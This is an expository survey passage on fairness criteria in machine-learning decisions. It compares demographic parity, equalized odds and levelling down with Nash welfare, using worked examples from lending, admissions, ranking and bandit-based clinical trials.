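The planner also uses the classifier's total number of approvals. So even when a stricter ε reduces approvals for both groups, the result maximizes some weighted sum for the smaller total. In their 2018 paper, Hu and Chen describe the link as "descriptive" and as groundwork for moral reasoning that still has to be done.

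### Demographic parity as positive and negative weights

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, study a lender who balances profit against welfare. The lender gives each applicant a profit score and a welfare score, and approves anyone for whom a weighted sum of the two is at least zero. They prove that maximizing profit under demographic parity leads to the same decisions as this rule with welfare scores that are zero or positive for everyone in the disadvantaged group and zero or negative for everyone in the advantaged group. A stricter parity constraint (a smaller ε) corresponds to more weight on welfare.

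For example, suppose that parity leads a lender to accept expected losses of up to 2 on applicants from group Y but require an expected profit of at least 1 on applicants from group X. If profit and welfare count equally, the lender acts as if an approval were worth 2 in Y and −1 in X. The −1 is hard to defend because no welfare function in the power family treats a gain to anyone as a harm. A loan to an applicant from X with an expected profit of 0.5 would benefit both the applicant and the lender, but the lender refuses it to satisfy parity.

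The result also implies that, under demographic parity, tightening ε never reduces the disadvantaged group's approvals, provided the lender can set a separate threshold for each group. The welfare scores stay fixed while their weight grows, so a tighter ε can only lower the profit that the lender demands from that group. In Hu and Chen's experiment, however, a single boundary applies to everyone and the constraint limits scores rather than approvals, which probably explains why the women's curve sometimes dips.

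Other criteria do not guarantee this. In the example by Ben-Porat and colleagues, equality of opportunity led a bank to lend less to the group that was already worse off.

### Equalized odds in college admissions

Equalized odds causes problems even when the number of places is fixed. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses the running example of a college that can admit only a set share of its applicants. Several decision-makers judge its admissions policy. Each values an admission at the applicant's chance of graduating, plus a bonus if the applicant belongs to an under-represented group. The bonus varies between decision-makers and is never negative.

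They examine a causal form of equalized odds, which requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. They prove that for almost every possible distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies this criterion is Pareto-dominated, meaning that every one of these decision-makers would prefer another policy with the same number of places. They extend the result to ordinary equalized odds.

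An efficient policy sets a cut-off for each group and admits everyone above it, because any other policy passes over stronger applicants for weaker ones in the same group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. Requiring equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate therefore determines both cut-offs. Equal rates among applicants who would not graduate then hold only by coincidence, and a college that requires these too has to give up strict cut-offs. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity each impose a single condition, so this argument does not apply to them.

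In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy that satisfied the criterion produced fewer graduates and admitted fewer members of the under-represented group than an available alternative.

The preferences in this theorem are those of decision-makers who all want more graduates and never object to more diversity, not those of the applicants. If the alternative policy fills the same places with more people from one group, it admits fewer from the other, and applicants who lose their places have no reason to prefer it. Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore show that equalized odds works against the aims of such a college, but not that it makes both groups worse off. Their theorem also covers only exact equality and does not give the size of the loss.

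### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down results naturally from how developers enforce parity. They imagine a system for predicting lung cancer that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients.

To put numbers on their example, suppose the system catches 70 of 100 future cancers among Black patients and 90 of 100 among white patients. The developers first relabel uncertain Black patients as high-risk. This raises the 70 to 80 but causes more false alarms, and they judge that going further would reduce accuracy too much. They can close the remaining gap of ten by relabelling some white patients as low-risk until the system catches only 80 of their cancers too. Equality of opportunity then holds exactly, but the second step adds ten missed cancers among white patients and helps no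 Black patients.

Developers take this second step because they usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least where the model is least certain, and both groups contain such cases. Raising the disadvantaged group to the other group's level would mean overriding more confident predictions.

The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular software toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Some of the AI Fairness 360 samples failed to improve fairness even on their own training data. In the results Mittelstadt and colleagues present, the group that had been behind improved and the group that had been ahead got worse. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether one group had to lose for the other to gain. Neither outcome Pareto-dominates the other, so these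 results don't show the effect Hu and Chen found.

Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a clearer case from computer vision. Zietlow and colleagues found that most of the methods they examined narrowed the gap in equality of opportunity by lowering the average detection rate for every group, probably because the models got worse overall. The developers had not measured error rates on data kept out of training, so they could not reliably pick out the fairer models.

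Developers often report only the gap between groups, which hides losses like these. A fall from 90 and 70 to 60 and 60 looks like a complete success because the gap is now zero. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for each group instead, such as the share of cancers that the system must catch. Like the welfare floor, such a minimum gives developers no reason to make anyone worse off to narrow the gap.

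### What can defenders of parity reply?

Philosophers have long used the same objection against strict egalitarians, who hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when it has no bad effects. If a city abolished its public housing, a strict egalitarian would have to call that an improvement in at least one respect, because access to the housing would then be perfectly equal.

Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. They can agree that the city has become more equal and still condemn the policy, because the loss to the tenants matters more. This answers the objection as a matter of philosophy, but it doesn't help a developer whose only measure of fairness is the gap, because she would also have to measure welfare to weigh it against equality.

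Hu and Chen accept that a gap between groups can itself be objectionable, and that reducing it sometimes matters more than raising the disadvantaged group's welfare. Inequality can also do harm that approval rates do not capture, for instance by stigmatizing a group or causing conflict. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this kind of argument in principle but doubt that it often justifies levelling down in practice. Developers rarely collect the evidence needed to support it, and withholding a benefit from one group without helping the other may damage solidarity between them.

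The strongest reason to keep parity in view is that discrimination is a wrong beyond the welfare it takes away. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses ten qualified applicants. In one version, the mistakes fall at random. In another, the lender refuses ten women because they are women. If a refusal lowers everyone's utility by the same amount and all the applicants start from the same position, a symmetric welfare function of individuals' utilities scores the two versions equally, just as it did the even and uneven splits of 100 loans. But in the second version, the lender also wrongs the women by discriminating against them. The law recognizes this wrong too, since bans on direct discrimination compare how someone treats one person with how they treat another.

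Equality of opportunity does reflect the difference, because the approval rate is lower among qualified women than among qualified men. But enforcing it may not get the ten women their loans. If there are as many qualified women as qualified men, the lender can close the gap by refusing ten qualified men as well. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore support using parity measures to detect possible discrimination, but object to using them as the target when choosing a model.

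## How does Nash welfare share out scarce places, and does it lead to equal rates?

A lender who can make only 100 loans cannot approve one more applicant without refusing someone else, so she has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Nash welfare, the member of the power family with p = 0, is the product of everyone's utilities. Its main advantage is that she doesn't have to measure different people's utilities in the same units.

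Suppose one outcome gives two people utilities of 5 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 3. The sum favours the first outcome, 6 to 5, and the product favours the second, 6 to 5. If we measure the second person's utility in units a third as large, the pairs become (5, 3) and (2, 9). The sum now favours the second outcome, 11 to 8, while the product still favours the second, 18 to 15, because the new units triple both products. The common-scale axiom requires rankings to stay the same only when everyone's units change together. Within the power family, only p = 0, the product, also keeps its ranking when one person's units change alone. According to *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026), Kaneko and Nakamura proved in 1979 that no other welfare function satisfies a set of classical axioms without comparing utilities between people.

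The product depends on percentage changes. Suppose a policy takes 1 unit from someone who has 4, a loss of a quarter, and gives something to someone who has 1. The product rises if the second person gains more than a third of a unit. The sum rises only if they gain more than one unit, while a planner who looks only at the worst off would accept any gain. Nash welfare therefore lies between these two rules.

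### Dividing goods without envy

Economists who study fair division ask how to split goods among people who value them differently. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. It is Pareto-optimal if no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. When the goods are divisible, like land, and the value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts, an allocation that maximizes Nash welfare is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal. Each of n people also gets at least 1/n of the value they place on all the goods.

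The division that maximizes the product of utilities works like a market in which everyone has the same budget. If the price of a good is the value its owner places on it divided by the owner's total utility, everyone's share costs 1. Nobody else can have a higher ratio of value to utility for that good, because giving them a little of it would then raise the product. So nobody could get more utility by spending 1 differently, and since every share costs 1, nobody would get more utility from someone else's share.

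Some goods cannot be split. If two people both want the only car, whoever goes without it will envy the other. Ghosh credits Caragiannis and colleagues (2019) with showing that an allocation that maximizes Nash welfare is still Pareto-optimal in such cases. It is also envy-free up to one good, meaning that any envy would disappear if one good were removed from the envied person's share.

For loans or jobs, this second guarantee rules out almost nothing. If nobody can get more than one loan, every way of handing out the loans satisfies it, because removing a person's only loan leaves nothing for others to envy. The guarantee for divisible goods is much stronger, but it applies only to places that people can share, for instance by taking turns or drawing lots.

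### Two candidates and two employers

The top position in a ranking is scarce, but a hiring site can share it out by showing different candidates first to different employers or by choosing the order at random. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) treats positions as goods to divide among the ranked items. In its example, two users each look only at the top item. Suppose the users are employers and the items are candidates A and B. Candidate A has a relevance of 0.8 to the first employer and 0.5 to the second, while B has a relevance of 0.3 to the first and 0.4 to the second.

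A candidate's impact is their share of each employer's top position times their relevance to that employer, summed over employers. The two candidates' impacts add up to the employers' total utility. The table's last column gives the impact B would have with A's positions, and B envies A whenever that value is higher than B's own impact.

| Ranking rule | Impact on A | Impact on B | Sum | Product | B in A's positions |
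|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum user utility | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Exposure proportional to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

A never envies B, but B envies A under the first two rules. The second rule was the usual approach to fair ranking. It measures merit by total relevance, which is 1.3 for A and 0.7 for B, and gives each candidate that much exposure. To serve employers as well as possible within this limit, the site shows A to the first employer every time and to the second employer 30% of the time. B's impact is then lower than it would be in a random order, because the rule counts views but not their value, much as parity criteria count decisions.

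Maximizing Nash welfare means showing A to the first employer and B to the second. Moving a small share s of a position from one candidate to the other lowers the product below 0.32. If B gets part of the first employer's position, the product becomes (0.8 − 0.8s)(0.4 + 0.3s) = 0.32 − 0.08s − 0.24s². If A gets part of the second employer's, it becomes (0.8 + 0.5s)(0.4 − 0.4s) = 0.32 − 0.12s − 0.2s². The sum of the logarithms has a single peak, so larger changes cannot raise the product either.

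Each candidate ends up with one top position, but this equality is a coincidence. If B's relevance to the second employer were 0.2 instead of 0.4, Nash welfare would be highest when B also had a sixth of the first employer's position. B would then get more exposure than A, 1.17 to 0.83, despite being less relevant to both employers. Saito and Joachims prove that envy-freeness amounts to equal exposure if every view is worth the same to every item, so equal rates again follow from an assumption about what people gain.

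### Guarantees and experiments

Saito and Joachims prove that when users see only the top item, the ranking with maximum Nash welfare is Pareto-optimal, envy-free and at least as good for every item as a random order. When users see several positions, the ranking is still Pareto-optimal, but the market argument no longer holds because an item cannot fill two positions in the same ranking. The other two properties then hold approximately, provided that each item has enough other items with almost the same relevance to every user and that the items do not greatly outnumber the users.

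Allocating exposure in proportion to merit gives no such guarantee. Saito and Joachims construct a market with equal numbers of users and items in which the least relevant item does worse and worse as the market grows. By their formulas, with 100 users and 100 items, this item gets at most 4% of the impact it would have in a random order. In the top item's positions, it would have at least 50 times the impact it gets now.

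They also ran simulations with 100 users, 50 items and five visible positions. When relevance depended most strongly on popularity, maximizing user utility left 80% of items with over 10% less impact than a random order would give them, and the exposure rule did the same to 40%. Under Nash welfare, no item lost that much, and there was almost no envy. This reduced user utility, and the reduction grew as popularity mattered more.

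A variant lets the platform favour users by raising each item's impact to the power of its merit before multiplying. In the example with two candidates, the impacts become 0.85 and 0.36, and neither candidate envies the other. In the simulations, the variant produced at least 40% less envy than the exposure rule, and user utility was at most about 4% lower. On Delicious, a real dataset of documents and their labels, it served users slightly better than the exposure rule but produced more envy. That test shows that the method copes with imperfect predictions of relevance, but it can't show that the measure captures anyone's interests, because the "items" were labels, which gain nothing from a high rank.

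### Selecting a fixed number of people

A lender cannot divide a loan approval between applicants, so she would rank them by added welfare, using Chen and colleagues' method. Suppose one person has a baseline utility of 1.0 and would gain 0.6 from a loan, while another has a baseline of 0.5 and would gain 0.4. The sum favours the first person, whose gain is larger. Nash welfare favours the second, whose utility would rise by 80% rather than 60%. The product of their utilities is 0.9 if the second person gets the loan and 0.8 if the first does. The choice switches from the first person to the second when p falls below about 0.35.

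Nash welfare leads to equal approval rates when percentage gains follow the same distribution in both groups, because one cut-off then approves the same share of each. If one group starts lower and gains the same absolute amounts, its percentage gains are larger, so its approval rate is higher.

Chen and colleagues work through three scenarios. Everyone in a group has the same baseline, which is lower in the disadvantaged group, and gains are spread evenly over a range.

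| Scenario | Gains in the advantaged group | Gains in the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, where disadvantaged candidates are less likely to be hired | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 1 |
| University places, where some disadvantaged students gain more than anyone else | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Mortgages, where some disadvantaged borrowers would default and lose their homes | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |

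In the first two scenarios, demographic parity usually requires only a mild aversion to inequality. For example, with places for 60% of the population, parity in the interview scenario is optimal at a p of about 0.17. Nash welfare is more averse to inequality, so it typically gives the disadvantaged group a higher approval rate than the advantaged group. For university places, parity is optimal at an even higher p, because the sum already reflects the large gains of the most talented students.

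Mortgages are different because a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with one. Approving those people is not optimal under any welfare function in the family, so this group's approval rate never exceeds two thirds. If the lender must approve 80% of the population, demographic parity is not optimal at any p.

The other criteria depend mainly on how many places there are. Chen and colleagues assume that 65% of the advantaged group and 50% of the disadvantaged group are qualified, which makes 60% overall. They also assume that qualified people gain more than unqualified people in the same group. The table shows the approval rates that each criterion requires, calculated from their theorems, in percent and with the advantaged group first.

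| Places, as a share of the population | Demographic parity | Equality of opportunity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 / 25 | 27 / 21 | any rates, if everyone approved is qualified |
| 60% | 60 / 60 | 65 / 50 | 65 / 50 |
| 80% | 80 / 80 | any rates, if all the qualified are approved | 87 / 67 |

When places are scarce, equality of opportunity is optimal at a higher p than demographic parity because it requires a lower approval rate in the disadvantaged group. When there are exactly as many places as qualified people, equality of opportunity requires the lender to approve every qualified person and nobody else. Chen and colleagues conclude that it then reflects only accuracy. Equalized odds also holds, because no unqualified person in either group gets a place. Predictive parity is informative only if the lender approves more people than are qualified, which Chen and colleagues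 think is rare, with parole as a possible exception.

These scenarios use invented numbers, so they don't show how often Nash welfare would favour a disadvantaged group in practice. A lender would need to know each group's baseline and gains. With Nash welfare, she doesn't have to put everyone's utility in the same units, but she still has to estimate each person's percentage gain, which requires knowing what counts as zero utility.

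### When someone has nothing

Nash welfare is a product of utilities, so a single utility of zero makes it zero. Under the benefit values that Heidari and colleagues use for COMPAS, a defendant wrongly labelled a future reoffender gets 0. Nash welfare therefore cannot distinguish between two models that each make at least one such error. This matters less in the ranking problem, where the platform can give every item some exposure.

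Adding a constant to everyone's utility removes the zeros, but the choice of constant can then decide which outcome ranks higher, as with the "+ 1" in the regression benefit.

### Fair chances or fair results?

Suppose two people want one place, and each has a utility of 4 with it and 1 without it. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of 2.5, so the product of expected utilities is 6.25. Giving the place directly to the first person yields a product of only 4. But after the toss, one person has 4 and the other has 1, so the product of realized utilities is 4 either way. Nash welfare therefore favours the coin toss only if the designer applies it to expected utilities, as Saito and Joachims do with their random rankings.

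Two papers from 2026 make opposite choices about whether to average rewards before or after applying the welfare function, though neither focuses on Nash welfare. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust the decisions of agents that have learned by trial and error, so that the benefits reach several parties more evenly. They first calculate each party's expected total reward, then apply a welfare function that gives the most weight to the worst off. They argue that averaging the welfare of realized results cannot guarantee fairness, because the welfare function is not linear. But non-linearity shows only that the two methods can give different results, not which is fairer.

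*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies when a generative AI tool should ask about a user's preferences before it produces something, and when it should guess. Guessing saves time but tends to favour majority tastes. The paper measures welfare by realized results. Under this measure, a random answer never does better than the best fixed answer, so a lottery has no value as a way to give people with unusual tastes a chance.

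They tested the trade-off on the preferences of 5,000 people among ten kinds of sushi, with each question subtracting 0.3 of the value of a correct guess from the user's utility. The best number of questions was four at p = 1, nine at p = −4 and all ten at p = −9. The pattern differs in their theoretical model because each question subtracts the full value of a correct guess, so asking about everything leaves everyone with zero. As p falls in that model, the best number of questions can rise at first but eventually drops to none.

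The better choice depends partly on whether luck evens out over repeated decisions. A candidate who appears in thousands of rankings will get roughly the expected exposure, but someone who applies for one mortgage either gets the loan or is refused, and an applicant who is refused may take little comfort from having had a fair chance.

### Sharing the cost of learning

The same choice arises when a system has to learn by trying options out on people. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among k options without knowing at first how good they are. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a clinical trial in which each of T patients receives one of k drugs. Early patients risk getting a worse drug while the algorithm learns which is best, and later patients benefit from what it learned.

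Researchers usually measure this cost by average regret, the best drug's mean effect minus the average of the patients' expected effects. Barman and colleagues replace that average with the geometric mean, the T-th root of the product, and call the result Nash regret:

Nash regret = μ* − (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)^(1/T),

where μ* is the best drug's mean effect and m_t is what patient t can expect before the algorithm chooses a drug.

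Suppose one drug has a mean effect of 0.8 and another 0.2, and there are 100 patients. One trial gives the worse drug to the first 20. A second trial tosses a coin to choose the drug for each of the first 40. In both trials, everyone else gets the better drug, and average regret is 0.12. But Nash regret is lower in the second trial (0.14, compared with 0.19 in the first) because the risk is spread over more people. Nash regret does not depend on which patients bear the risk, so it would be the same even if the first 40 all came from one group.

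The upper confidence bound method, a standard algorithm, can do badly on this measure. It always picks the drug with the highest plausible value, which is the drug's observed average plus a margin that shrinks each time the drug is tried. Barman and colleagues show that this method can give a nearly useless drug to a few early patients, which brings the geometric mean close to zero. Their own algorithm starts by choosing among the k drugs at random, so every early patient can expect at least 1/k of the best drug's effect. It then uses a margin that is smaller for drugs with poor results. Over T patients, its Nash regret is at most of the order of √(k log T / T), so quadrupling the number of patients roughly halves this bound. No algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a logarithmic factor, even for average regret.

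Ghosh objects that a clinical trial happens only once, so an average over imaginary repetitions means little to its patients. He instead takes the geometric mean over the drugs patients actually receive. On that measure, the two trials above are almost equal, at about 0.19 each, because about 20 people get the worse drug either way. He proves that an algorithm can still achieve nearly the same rate as before, with high probability in a single run.

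But Ghosh has to assume that every drug has a positive mean effect, because giving even one patient a drug with no effect would make the product zero. He also uses each drug's mean effect, not whether it worked for the patient. Barman and colleagues had rejected a measure based on patients' actual results because one failed treatment could ruin the score of a trial that gave everyone the best drug.

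Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, consider options whose mean reward is a weighted sum of d attributes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they reduce the guaranteed Nash regret from the order of d^(5/4)/√T to d/√T, which is the best possible rate. Their guarantee has the same rate for all p of 0 or more, but for p below 0 it is worse by a factor of d^(|p|/2) × max(1, |p|). With ten attributes and p = −2, this factor is 20, so the same guarantee takes roughly 400 times as many rounds. Regret also rose as p fell in their experiments on web search data. They leave open whether a better guarantee is possible for p below −1.
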